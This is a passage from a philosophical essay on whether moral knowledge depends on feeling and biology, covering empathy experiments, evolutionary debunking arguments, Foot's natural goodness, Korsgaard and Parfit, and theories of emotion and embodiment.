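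Empathy apparently more than doubled the share of students who let Sheri jump the queue. However, the experiment recorded what they did, not what they thought was right. In another experiment in the same paper, people divided a pleasant task and an unpleasant one between two strangers, and some favoured the stranger they felt for. These people agreed with everyone else that favouring someone was less fair and less moral. Empathy seems to have led them to act against their judgement without changing that judgement. This is a good reason to be careful about empathy when deciding what to do, but it doesn't show that empathy misleads people about what is fair.

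The students had also heard only one child speak. If they had listened to the parents of a sicker child higher up the list, they might have left Sheri where she was. Batson's result therefore shows the effect of imagining only one side of a conflict, and the daughter who pleads with the nurse in the corridor may sway the nurse in the same way.

### Gifts to one named child

Bloom's charge that empathy is innumerate relies on the *identifiable victim effect*, a tendency to give more to one person we know something about than to many people described by a statistic. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to fill in questionnaires, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others read about food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries. In one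 experiment, a third group read both Rokia's story and the statistics.

| What people read | Average gift |
|---|---|
| Rokia's story | $2.38 |
| The statistics | $1.14 |
| Both | $1.43 |

Telling people about the millions of others seemed to make them less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, the researchers explained this effect to some people before asking for money. People who heard no explanation gave $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 when they had read the statistics, while those who heard it gave $1.36 and $1.26. Reflecting on the effect removed nearly all of the difference, but it did so by making people give less to Rokia, and it hardly increased what they gave to anyone else.

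In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the main parts of this study online with about a thousand people. They found no difference between gifts to Rokia and gifts to the larger group, so there was no effect that an explanation could remove. They also reanalysed the earlier literature and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. Their participants only said what they would give, whereas Small and colleagues had asked for real money, and a story may move people less when they aren't giving real money. But the replication was much larger than the original, and an earlier review that combined dozens of experiments had found only a very small average effect. We can no longer safely assume that people usually give twice as much to one named child.

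Maier and colleagues suggest that people may instead be insensitive to the number of victims, giving about the same whether they read about one or millions. This insensitivity could also be a fault, but small gifts are a poor test of it. Two dollars buys the same amount of food however many people are hungry, so giving $2 in both cases isn't a mistake. A better test would ask people to choose between saving one child and saving ten.

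Outside the laboratory, a single victim can attract attention. In September 2015, newspapers printed a photograph of a drowned Syrian boy on a Turkish beach. Kauppinen recalls that many people only then came to believe that Europe ought to help refugees, although they already knew that large numbers were risking their lives. In Sweden, donations to a Red Cross fund for refugees rose sharply the following week but had fallen a long way by the end of the next month. Although Bloom could cite this as evidence that empathy is fickle, the people who began to care after seeing the photograph had been wrong to ignore the refugees before, and more statistics would probably not have changed their minds.

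Prinz wants people to respond to injustice with anger and guilt instead of empathy. He thinks we can attach these feelings to kinds of act without picturing each victim. But people often direct anger at the wrong person or feel too much of it. Anger and guilt are also feelings, so even a completely successful argument against empathy would not refute epistemic sentimentalism.

### What corrects empathy?

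Kauppinen agrees with Bloom and Prinz that our first empathic reactions are a bad guide. He describes a beggar who politely asks a rich man for the price of a coffee. The rich man says "Not for you, my friend" and walks on, and the beggar mutters that the man is a jerk. An onlooker who imagines being the beggar will resent the rich man. If she later hears the rich man explain how hard he worked for his money, she may start to resent the beggar. She can't comfortably feel both resentments, so she has to adjust her feelings. She could have a drink with the rich man and forget the beggar, but then she will quarrel with everyone who has taken the beggar's side.

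According to Kauppinen, *regulated empathy* is more reliable. The onlooker considers in turn how the act looks to each person it affects, and sets aside any loyalties and ambitions that others can't be expected to share. This should strengthen her feelings for people who are distant or unlike her and weaken those for her friends. Kauppinen uses this idea against the philosopher Michael Slote, who accepts our natural empathy as it is and concludes that the obligation not to kill is stronger face to face than from the air. Kauppinen asks us to compare a soldier who shoots a harmless Afghan family with a drone operator in Miami who fires a missile at one, both acting out of frustration. The soldier may seem more callous, but if we imagine being in either family, we will resent the killer just as much.

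Some evidence suggests that people can regulate their feelings in this way. Eran Halperin and colleagues showed Israelis a presentation designed to make them angry with Palestinians. Those whom the researchers had asked to respond with detachment, like scientists, reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies. In a second experiment, about the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership, the researchers found a similar effect that lasted five months. But they asked people to be detached, not to imagine the other side's situation. Kauppinen also notes that they didn't ask for moral judgements. The experiments show that people can weaken a feeling, which is easier than coming to feel for a stranger.

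Prinz replies that the common point of view is psychologically unrealistic, because people rarely take it up and nobody can empathise with every person in need. Kauppinen answers that they don't have to, because people can form general principles from their responses to small, clear cases and then apply them to cases too large or complicated for empathy. Someone who has imagined waiting for treatment, first as the sickest child and then as a child like Sheri, may come to accept that the sickest should go first. She can then apply that rule to a list of four hundred names without feeling anything for the people on it.

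It isn't obvious whether feeling or reason makes the correction here. Feeling is involved, since the onlooker starts with one resentment and ends with another. But she also has to notice that she has heard only one side, and to see that being the rich man's friend doesn't make his conduct any better. The role of reasoning is even clearer when numbers matter. Nobody feels ten times as much distress for ten children as for one, so anyone who gives the ten their due must do it by counting.

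Consistency alone doesn't determine which way we should correct our feelings, although rationalists may conclude from such corrections that reason governs moral judgment. Someone who cares more about Rokia than about other hungry children could become consistent by caring more about the others or by caring less about Rokia. The people to whom Small and colleagues explained the effect apparently came to care less about Rokia. Most of us think it is better to care more about the others, because we already think Rokia's hunger deserves the concern we feel for it. A sentimentalist will say that we learned this through feeling. A rationalist can answer that anyone who understands what hunger is can see that it gives others a reason to help. The corrections are compatible with both answers, so to decide between them we would need to know where our confidence that Rokia's hunger deserves concern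 comes from.

### The evolutionary challenge

Some philosophers think we do know where it comes from, and that the answer should make us less confident. Their argument, in a simplified version of the one that Kauppinen adapts from the philosopher Katia Vavova, runs:

1. Affective reactions strongly influence some of our central moral beliefs.
2. Natural selection shaped those reactions according to what helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was morally true.
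3. What helps creatures to reproduce and what is morally true often differ.
4. So if those beliefs are true, it is only by luck, and we aren't justified in holding them.

Reasoning more carefully from the same reactions would not help. If I believe that incest is always wrong only because I have an evolved aversion to it, the argument applies equally to my conclusion that Julie and Mark did wrong, however good my logic is.

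Sharon Street gave the best-known version of this argument in 2006. She argues against realism about value, which she defines as the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. She asks the realist how these truths are related to the forces that shaped our attitudes. If they are unrelated, we could have found out what is right only by a remarkable coincidence, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat.

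The realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and this would have happened whether or not they ought to have cared. Eyesight is different, because we can't explain why seeing leopards helped our ancestors survive without assuming that the leopards were there.

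Street gives up realism rather than conclude that nobody knows right from wrong. She holds that what is valuable for us depends on which of our values would survive if we tested them against one another. On this view, natural selection supplied the values we start from, and these are not evidence about something separate from us. Richard Joyce is more sceptical. He imagines discovering that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because someone gave you a pill that produces this belief. Napoleon may still have lost, but you would no longer have any justification for believing it. Joyce thinks natural selection gave us all our moral beliefs in a similar way, which leaves them unjustified too.

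David Enoch defends realism by rejecting the third step. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection made us value our own survival and our children's, so it pushed us toward a moral truth, and we can reason from there to others. This looks circular, since Enoch uses a moral belief to support moral beliefs. But Vavova points out that the third step makes a moral assumption too. Nobody can judge how far adaptive beliefs are from true ones without some idea of what is morally true. The third step sounds so plausible because we are confident that it would be wrong to wipe out a neighbouring tribe for its food, however many descendants this would give us. Someone who had suspended all her moral beliefs would have no reason to accept it. So the argument seems to fail against all our moral beliefs at once, though it may still work against particular ones if we hold others fixed.

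### Can it refute only some intuitions?

Peter Singer and Joshua Greene use the argument in this limited way. In 2005 Singer pointed out that for most of human history people could kill one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. He argued that we therefore evolved a strong aversion to such acts but no similar aversion to flipping a switch, which would explain why most people refuse to push the man off the footbridge but would divert the trolley. Singer thinks it can't matter morally whether a way of killing has existed for a million years or only two hundred. He therefore rejects the reaction to pushing and keeps the judgement that it is better for one person to die than five.

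Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the science adds nothing to this argument. Brain scans and prehistory can show at most that our reaction depends on how close and physical the harm is. The argument also needs the premise that closeness doesn't matter morally, and we get that premise by thinking about ethics. Berker also doubts that our reactions depend on closeness. He uses a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which five people sit on a huge turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to carry them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. This is a close and physical way to kill someone, yet it seems much more acceptable than pushing the man. Perhaps people object to using the man's body to stop the trolley, and showing that they are wrong to object would take a moral argument.

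Greene replied in 2014 that he needs a moral premise, but only one that nearly everyone accepts. If researchers found that juries punished black defendants more harshly for the same crime, we would need the research to know that race had affected the verdicts, but not to know that race is irrelevant to guilt. Similarly, in a 2009 experiment by Greene and colleagues, 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand, but 63% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor from a distance. In both cases, the man's death is a means of stopping the trolley. Few people would say on reflection that using one's muscles matters so much, so the difference in approval is a good reason to trust the reaction to pushing less, though not to ignore it completely. More than a third of people still disapproved of using the trapdoor, and Greene would need a different argument to dismiss their view.

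Guy Kahane thinks that the evolutionary argument, if we accept it, also discredits beliefs that Singer and Greene want to keep. As utilitarians, they believe that suffering is bad, but evolution can explain that belief too. An animal that didn't mind pain would soon have died of its injuries, and one that ignored its offspring's pain would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the reaction to pushing a man, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad, and then we have no reason to save the five.

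Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to find a principle that escapes the argument. They chose Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, that each of us ought to regard the good of any other individual as much as our own. Selection should have worked against such a principle, because people who gave up their food for distant strangers would have had fewer children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that we accept it because we can reason. Reasoning evolved because it was useful, but it can lead us to conclusions that were of no use to our ancestors, as in higher mathematics. They also require that an intuition still seem self-evident after careful reflection, and that other careful thinkers agree with it. In their view, universal benevolence passes these tests, while favouring ourselves or our relatives does not, because evolution explains it so easily.

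De Lazari-Radek and Singer credit reason with Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good counts equally, but the principle may have other origins. People who praise impartiality often gain a good reputation by it, and praise requires much less sacrifice than giving away food. We may also have reached the principle by extending to strangers a sympathy that first evolved for relatives. Kahane's 2014 reply goes further, arguing that the principle doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. To apply it, de Lazari-Radek and Singer must add something like the claim that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and evolution explains that belief at least as well as it explains our love for our children. They could answer that someone in pain can tell it is bad from how it feels, without relying on an instinct about what matters. That is plausible, but it means that even the principle they credit to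 reason needs a feeling to give it content.

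## Are moral standards tied to the human way of life?

Pain may be bad for any animal that feels it, but much of human morality concerns things that only some animals need. People make promises because they rely on one another, and they have duties to their children because human babies are helpless. The intelligent hive bees that Darwin imagined would presumably have other duties. Some philosophers who follow Aristotle think all moral standards depend in this way on how a kind of creature lives. On this view, called *Aristotelian naturalism*, a morally good person is a good human being in roughly the way that an oak with deep roots is a good oak.

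### Wolves hunt in packs

The modern version starts from an observation about logic. When the narrator of a wildlife film says that wolves hunt in packs, he doesn't mean that all of them do, and he doesn't need to have counted how many do. Michael Thompson, a former student of the philosopher Philippa Foot, calls such statements *natural-historical judgements*. In *Apprehending Human Form* (2004), he imagines a naturalist who discovers a new species, the umbrella jelly. She writes that the adult lays hundreds of eggs, and that the egg becomes a polyp and then an adult. Her description is true even though nearly all the eggs die before adulthood. If even a sizeable share survived, the sea would soon fill with umbrella jellies.

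These judgements also combine in a way that statistics don't. If wolves hunt in packs and wolves breed in late winter, then wolves hunt in packs and breed in late winter. But if 60% of wolves had one feature and 60% had another, as few as 20% might have both. A full description of the wolf could be true even if no wolf has ever matched every detail.

The standard for judging an organism sound or defective comes from how its species lives, not from the speaker's wishes. A doctor can say that the pork tapeworm grips the gut with hooks, and that one without hooks is defective, while hoping that every tapeworm dies. In Thompson's example, a naturalist at first takes a jelly for a deformed specimen of the familiar cross jelly. Once she realises that it belongs to another species, she can see that its short tentacles are sound.

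Not every missing feature is a defect. In the interview *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009), Foot says that a peacock needs the colour in its tail to get a mate, but that a blue tit without its small patch of blue would, as far as she knows, only be unusual. Biologists have found that blue tits choose mates partly by the colour of their crowns, so her example may be mistaken. Such a mistake would show that people can be wrong about what counts as a defect, which supports her view that these judgements are objective.

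### From wolves to promises

Foot applied this kind of judgement to people in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She took from Elizabeth Anscombe the idea that a creature needs something if some good in its life depends on it. Wolves depend on hunting together, so a wolf that eats its share but never joins the hunt has a defect. Humans depend on getting one another to do things. Anscombe pointed out that you can make a man fall over by pushing him, but you can't make him write a letter that way. People who can bind themselves by promising can do far more together, so someone who doesn't treat his promise as a reason to act also has a defect, which Foot says is in his will.

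One of Foot's examples is the explorer Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him. One day he found the man asleep and badly wanted to take a picture. The servant would never have known, but Miklouho-Maclay kept his promise. Breaking it would apparently have harmed nobody. Foot argues that it would still have been wrong, because human communities depend on trust and, even more, on mutual respect, and someone who keeps his word only when he might be caught offers neither. The same would be true of a nurse who lied to her patients only when they would die before finding out.

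A selfish man might agree that he is a defective human being and ask why he should care. In the interview, Foot compares him with a young smoker who says he doesn't mind the chance of lung cancer in twenty years. Most of us think the smoker is being silly, so we must think he has a reason to look after his health whether or not he cares about it. Foot sees no good ground for denying that the selfish man likewise has a reason to be just.

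Sanford Levy (2009) argues that natural goodness is not an adequate foundation for practical rationality, even if it is a genuine kind of goodness. Foot's comparison between the smoker and the unjust man shows that reasons don't all come from present desires. But it seems to leave a gap, because a smoker who gets cancer has harmed himself, whereas an unjust man may benefit greatly from his injustice.

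Rosalind Hursthouse set out the standard in more detail in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She says we judge a social animal by how well its parts, actions and emotions serve four ends: its own survival, the continuation of its species, its characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. Human virtues are character traits that serve these ends. Hursthouse therefore doubts that the kind of completely impersonal benevolence Singer recommends would be a virtue, because people who gave their own children no special care might not keep families and communities going.

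She adds that humans, unlike wolves, have no single characteristic way of pursuing the four ends. Our characteristic way is to do whatever we can rightly see we have reason to do. This stops her theory from requiring everyone to have children. But it means we must know what we have reason to do before we can tell whether someone is living well as a human being.

### The wolf that learns to reason

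John McDowell, who also draws on Aristotle, raised the best-known objection in 1995. He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It still feels the urge to join the hunt, but it can now ask why it should. If it is told that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree but point out that it could doze through the hunt and still get some of the meat. Similarly, a man who wonders whether he should keep his promises may accept everything Foot says about human needs and still wonder.

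McDowell still thinks ethics is connected to nature. In his account, a lioness defends her cubs by instinct, whereas a kind person acts kindly because he is aware that the situation calls for it. He thinks a good upbringing gives people a *second nature* that lets them recognise such reasons. They can question any particular reason, but only by relying on others they still accept. Nobody can set aside all of these reasons and still prove to the wolf that it should care about the pack.

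Foot's defenders reply that she never meant human needs to be the promise-keeper's reason. Miklouho-Maclay's reason for not taking the photograph was that he had promised not to. Human needs explain why he reasoned well in treating the promise as a reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* puts it, nature is normative for our reasoning but not directly for our actions. Hlobil and Nieswandt's *Foot Without Achilles' Heel* also argues that critics misread Foot as deriving our duties from a duty to be a good human being.

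Foot has a good reply to a wolf that asks for a reason to hunt. If the wolf asks why it should reason as good wolves do, she can say that it is asking for a reason to do what it has reason to do, which makes no sense. But a clever wolf would dispute that good reasoning, even for a wolf, includes concern for the pack, and Foot needs to show that it does.

### Two ways of being rooted in biology

Evolutionary biology can't supply this standard for her. When biologists say what a trait is for, they often mean the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and that effect need not be good for the animal or its species. William FitzPatrick made this objection to Aristotelian naturalists in 2000. Male elephant seals, for example, fight so violently over females that they sometimes crush pups, yet the winners leave more offspring. If we took our standard from selection, jealousy and cruelty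 to outsiders might count as human virtues.

Foot denies that human good is the same as survival and reproduction. In her view, being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have any is not. She also discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who accepted execution rather than serve in the SS. She thinks he chose rationally, and that any theory of rationality that implies otherwise is mistaken.

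Thompson's followers add that biologists rely on natural-historical judgements. Amoebas and human cells divide in much the same way, but an amoeba reproduces by dividing and a human being doesn't. Nobody could tell this by looking only at the dividing cell. This seems right, but it shows only that biologists need some idea of how a kind of creature lives, which they can have without assuming that the creature would be living well if it were just.

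Thompson thinks we know some things about the human way of life from within. If I am hungry, or am carrying a camera upstairs to put it away, I normally know this without observing myself. But I could not be hungry or act on purpose unless creatures of my kind had those capacities. So I can learn something about human beings by reflecting on my own case, while a Martian would have to observe us to learn it. Thompson suggests that we may also know from within how humans ought to act.

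He claims only that this is possible, and his examples do little to show that it is true. People rarely disagree about whether humans feel hunger, but those who reflect on how to live reach opposite conclusions. Callicles, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, thinks that ordinary justice wrongly restrains strong people. Thompson accepts that Callicles could agree with Foot about what "a good human being" means and disagree only about what such a person is like. We would have to answer Callicles by arguing about how to live, because biology and logic would not be enough.

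The claim that morality is rooted in biology could mean that evolution explains our moral feelings, or even that it determines what morality is for. It could also mean that moral standards, like standards of good eyesight, apply to creatures as members of a kind. Foot and Thompson hold this second view, and findings about oxytocin neither support nor refute it. The view doesn't imply that moral reasoning requires emotion. It also doesn't imply that only humans can know what is good for humans, since a human vet can tell when a horse is lame.

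### Resentment and the objective attitude

P. F. Strawson connected morality with human life through the emotions people feel toward one another. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he points out that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. We feel resentment when others show us ill will or indifference, and gratitude when they show us good will. We feel indignation when someone treats others badly, and guilt when we have done so ourselves.

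We usually stop resenting someone for hurting us when we learn that he was pushed. If the person is a small child or severely deluded, we may take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. A nurse takes this attitude toward a patient when she considers only which answer will keep him calm. People often resent a kind lie when they discover it, perhaps because the liar took this attitude toward them.

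Strawson was replying to philosophers who think nobody deserves resentment if all our acts have causes beyond our control. He thought no such theory could make us give up these feelings altogether. We can take the objective attitude for a while, perhaps to escape the strain of dealing with someone, but we couldn't live with our friends and families like that. Even if we could choose, it would be sensible to decide by how much human life would gain or lose. We can criticise particular resentments as unfair, but he thought the whole framework of such attitudes comes with human society and needs no justification from outside.

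Strawson gave little evidence that we couldn't abandon the practice of holding people responsible. The philosopher Derk Pereboom thinks we could respond to wrongdoing with sadness and a determination to protect people, and many Buddhists try to overcome anger. Something inescapable can also be misleading, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two equal lines look unequal even when we know they are equal. Strawson could answer that we can measure the lines, but have no comparable way to check the whole practice. This would be a strong defence of the human practice, but it gives us no reason to think that all intelligent creatures must share it.

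### Going on in the same way

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that shared reactions underlie our use of language in general. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a pupil who correctly adds two up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His teacher can give more examples, but the pupil could misunderstand those too. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally looks from the fingertip toward the wrist when a person points. Explanations work for the rest of us because we react alike. Wittgenstein concludes that people who share a language must agree in many of their judgements as well as their definitions, and he calls this agreement in "form of life".

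McDowell applied this idea to virtues such as kindness. Nobody can write down a rule for what is kind in every situation. The nurse learned the word "kind" from examples. She can tell what would be kind when a dying man asks lightly about the spring because she finds much the same things touching or cruel as the people who taught her. A creature without these reactions might learn all the examples and then apply the word in ways that made no sense to us.

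We may need shared reactions to have a common idea of kindness, but that doesn't show that the value of kindness depends on us, or that moral judgements are true only for humans. Wittgenstein's example is about arithmetic, and few people think that 1,000 plus 2 equals 1,002 only for us. He also denied that human agreement decides what is true.

### Which side are you on?

Bernard Williams defended a human point of view more directly in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003. Singer and others had argued that preferring a human to an animal with similar abilities just because she is human is a prejudice, like racism. Williams replied that we can give humans special concern without believing they are important to the universe, since nothing is. Human beings matter to us, and "she's a human being" is an ordinary reason for helping someone. He thought racists, by contrast,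 usually feel a need to back up their preferences with false claims about other races. We can also care about animals from a human point of view, since compassion for them is a human concern.

Williams imagines benevolent, far-sighted aliens who come to Earth and conclude that it would be better to get rid of us. He thinks the only question left then would be which side we were on. Singer answers that people ask this question in wars and political witch-hunts to silence anyone who doubts their own side. His reply seems fair. Loyalty could explain why we would resist the aliens, but we would also want to tell them they were wrong. Williams could say they would be wrong by human standards, but he gives little reason to think they would have to care about those standards.

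### Reasons for any rational being

Christine Korsgaard agrees with Kant that the moral law binds every rational being. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues roughly as follows:

1. A being that can step back from its desires needs a reason to act on one.
2. It finds reasons in its idea of who it is, for instance a nurse or a parent.
3. It needs such an idea only because it is a reflective being. So whenever it acts for a reason, it treats its own rational nature as valuable.
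4. If its own rational nature is valuable, so is everyone else's.
5. So it must respect every rational being.

The fourth step is the hardest to defend, since an egoist may value his rational nature only because it is his. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, are essentially public. If my pain gives me a reason, others can share that reason. But you could fully understand why I want my pain to stop and still ask why you should help.

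Derek Parfit reached a similarly universal view without trying to derive it from the nature of agency. In *On What Matters* (2011), he holds that truths about reasons, like truths of arithmetic, don't depend on anyone's attitudes. He had earlier imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as we do, except those on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will feel just as bad. His preferences may be consistent, but most people think he is irrational.

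Sharon Street, whose evolutionary argument led her to reject independent moral truths, defends a form of *constructivism*. Constructivists think some procedure or point of view determines what is right or reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* gives the example of John Rawls, who held that principles of justice are those free and equal people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. In Street's version, your reasons depend on what your own point of view would be if you tested your values against one another. People can therefore be wrong about their reasons. An official who cheats the poor but values fairness has a reason to stop, even if he hasn't noticed the conflict.

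The philosopher Walden describes Korsgaard and Street as disagreeing about whether practical reason as such commits us to anything substantive. The test case is Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer, makes no mistakes of fact or logic, and has values that all fit together. Street accepts that he has most reason to torture people, though the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him. She thinks this sounds worse than it is because we picture a human tyrant, whose many attachments and fears would conflict with his cruelty, rather than a being without such conflicts, which would be profoundly alien.

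That is probably true of human tyrants, but it doesn't help the alien's victims. If one of them begged him to stop, she would be asking him to do something he had no reason to do. Foot can say that a human Caligula is defective and has reasons to stop, even if stopping would serve nothing he values. But she couldn't say this about a member of a species whose characteristic life consisted of tormenting others.

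### Creatures that live alone

Suppose the sea on another planet contains intelligent creatures called drifters. Each hatches alone, feeds itself from the first day and never needs help, and none of them raise their young. They feel pain, and can talk when they meet. One drifter finds another in agony under a rock. It could roll the rock away in a minute without risk, but it looks and swims on, and no drifter would think worse of it.

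Thompson discusses Martians for whom justice may have no place, but the other philosophers' verdicts have to be worked out from their general views.

| View | Did the drifter do wrong? |
|---|---|
| Foot and Thompson | Probably not, if nothing in the drifters' way of life depends on helping; their ethics is different |
| Strawson | If drifters never feel resentment or guilt, they have little that we would recognise as morality |
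| Williams | By human standards, perhaps, but there is no higher standpoint from which to judge |
| Korsgaard | Yes, because it can reflect on its reasons and so must value other rational beings |
| Parfit | Yes, because the other's agony is a reason to help, whatever drifters are like |
| Street | It had a reason to help only if its own values implied one |

Everyone can agree that the drifters' duties would differ from ours in many ways. Kantians don't think creatures without helpless young need nurseries, just as people without cars don't need traffic laws. Drifters might also need courage and self-control, which Foot counts as virtues because she doesn't limit virtue to concern for others. Whether we call that an ethics is partly a choice of words. The real disagreement is about whether the trapped drifter's pain gives the other drifter a reason to help.

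Thompson says that we can't think of anything when we ask what would count as a reason for Martians. That is easier to accept for promises than for pain. The passing drifter has been in pain itself and knows why the other wants to get out. Unlike a shark, which we don't blame for swimming past, the drifter can ask itself whether it ought to stop. Korsgaard and Parfit's verdict therefore seems more natural here. Still, our confidence in it is weak evidence against Foot and Thompson. We are animals that raise our young and depend on one another, so we would probably feel this way even if Foot and Thompson were right.

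Their view has an awkward consequence if a human diver visits the planet. A diver who ignored the trapped drifter would be callous, because humane people care about suffering in other species, but there would be nothing wrong with a drifter that swam past a diver trapped under the same rock.

The drifters may also be less independent than the story suggests. If Wittgenstein is right, talking to each other would require them to mostly agree in their judgements and say what they think. A drifter that asked others where the food was and usually heard lies would have no use for their answers. So if conversation is any part of how drifters live well, by Foot's reasoning they need at least some honesty.

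## Does caring about anything require a living body?

The drifters raise no young and need no help, but they have to eat, they can be hurt, and they will die. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that having to keep itself alive is enough to give a creature a stake in what happens. His argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) starts from metabolism. A stone lasts by keeping the matter it has, but an animal has to keep replacing its matter by taking in food and air, and it dies if it stops for long. Things around the animal can therefore be good or bad for it, which isn't true of a stone.

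Jonas was replying to engineers who had said that a torpedo steering by the sound of a ship has a purpose. He argued that the torpedo gains nothing by hitting the ship, because it exists whether it is running or switched off. An animal exists only as long as its body keeps working. If Jonas is right, his argument supports the claim that affect needs a living body, which is half of the second premise in the argument from feeling to biology.

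### Sugar for a bacterium

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as *autopoietic*, or self-producing, because its chemical reactions make the membrane that holds them together. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) conclude from this that meaning and value are real features of life, because a cell that keeps itself separate from its surroundings has a point of view from which those surroundings are good or bad. Since Kant, they say, people have usually thought instead that observers add purposes to organisms, so that a heart only looks as if it is for something.

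The standard example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising, so it gradually moves to where there is more. Evan Thompson (2011), a philosopher who worked with Varela, says that bacteria do this because sugar is food for them and more of it is better than less. A chemist could describe a sugar molecule completely without mentioning food, because sugar is food only for something with a metabolism that can use it.

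Thompson adds that besides producing itself, a cell must monitor itself and adjust when conditions improve or deteriorate. He takes this condition, called *adaptivity*, from the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo. Without it, a cell could rebuild itself until its supplies ran out, but nothing would make it better or worse off while it was alive.

The bacterium doesn't fit this account as well as it seems to. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it can't use as food and ignores others that it can. Its receptors respond to certain molecules whether or not it can use them. Thompson could say that a bacterium swimming toward a useless chemical is making a mistake, like someone who eats wax fruit. But a biologist can explain why we call it a mistake without assuming that the bacterium has a point of view. Natural selection favoured swimming because it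 usually led to food.

The paper *Living systems* objects more broadly that we should study life like any other natural phenomenon, without assuming goals or purposes, and that nothing in how organisms interact with their surroundings justifies assuming them. Varela once thought so too, and in the 1970s he and Maturana described living things as machines without purposes.

I think this objection leaves open whether things can be good or bad for a bacterium, but what is good for a thing need not matter to it. A gardener who forgets to water a tomato plant harms it but doesn't upset it. *Emotion and ethics* (Colombetti and Torrance, 2009) says that a living system is "by definition concerned with its own continuation". We can define "concerned" that way, just as we can count any state that moves a creature toward sugar as affect, but neither definition gives us a reason to think that the bacterium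 minds whether it finds sugar.

### Damasio on feeling how the body is doing

Antonio Damasio, the neurologist who studied EVR, tries to explain how needing something could become caring about it. He starts with *homeostasis*, the regulation that keeps temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits an organism can survive. Most of this regulation happens without any feeling. But an animal with a complex enough nervous system also keeps an updated representation of its body's state, and Damasio thinks feelings such as thirst, pain and well-being are the experience of that state. A thirsty animal can then do things that reflexes alone would not produce, such as leaving a comfortable place to look for water.

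Damasio and Kingson Man applied the idea to robots in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. When a chess program wins, it achieves something its programmers wanted. Man and Damasio propose building a machine from soft, vulnerable materials, so that it could come to harm, and giving it the goal of preserving itself. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think a robot able to sense a threat to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide it to safety.

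Such a robot would not be alive in Jonas's sense, because it would not make its own skin or motors. If it did come to care about its survival, caring would require something that can be damaged and regulates itself, but not a metabolism. However, a phone that dims its screen when the battery is low also regulates itself to keep running, and nobody thinks it cares about doing so. Man and Damasio write of an "artificial equivalent of feeling", but we can't tell from a vulnerable body alone whether a robot with that equivalent would feel anything.

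### What is an emotion?

In *What Is an Emotion?* (1884), William James argued that when someone meets a bear, her body reacts first and her fear is her feeling of that reaction. The usual view is that she trembles because she is frightened. James asked readers to imagine fear without the racing heart, shallow breathing, trembling lips or gooseflesh, and he thought only a cold judgement that there is danger would remain.

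In 1927 the physiologist Walter Cannon objected that our internal organs react in much the same way in fear and in rage, and too slowly to produce either. Another puzzle is how a racing heart could be *about* a bear. Prinz, who defends a version of James's theory in *Gut Reactions* (2004), compares fear to a smoke alarm, which responds only to particles in the air but indicates fire because fires usually put the particles there. He thinks fear likewise registers changes in the body but represents danger, because danger usually causes those changes. He also accepts, as Damasio does with his "as-if" loop, that the brain can sometimes produce a feeling without waiting for the body.

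Martha Nussbaum thinks that emotions are judgements of value. She begins *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) with the death of her mother, who died shortly before Nussbaum reached the hospital. Nussbaum argues that her grief was the judgement that someone of enormous importance in her life was gone for good. Her stomach may have churned one day and she may have felt only tired the next, but she was grieving on both days. She therefore leaves bodily sensations out of her definition of grief, although she accepts that all human emotions happen in bodies. She still thinks that emotions require some vulnerability, because they concern things we need and can't fully control, which means that a being that needed nothing could not grieve.

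Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, fear is whatever state is typically caused by threats, takes over attention and makes the creature try to escape. A state with these causes and effects could be made of almost anything. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a Martian with a hydraulic mind, whose pain consists of small cavities inflating in its feet. Lewis says the Martian is in pain if pinching it makes the cavities inflate, and the inflation makes it groan and try to stop the pinching. A critic can accept that the Martian has a *functional emotion*, a state that affects thought and behaviour as an emotion does, but still ask how we know that the Martian feels anything.

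If James or Prinz is right, affect requires a body, or at least a brain that can represent one. If Nussbaum is right, it requires only something to lose. If functionalism is right, it requires neither, as long as something else can fill the role. No experiment alone can settle which theory is right, but we can test James's prediction that people who get much less feedback from their bodies should feel much less emotion.

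### People with less feedback from the body

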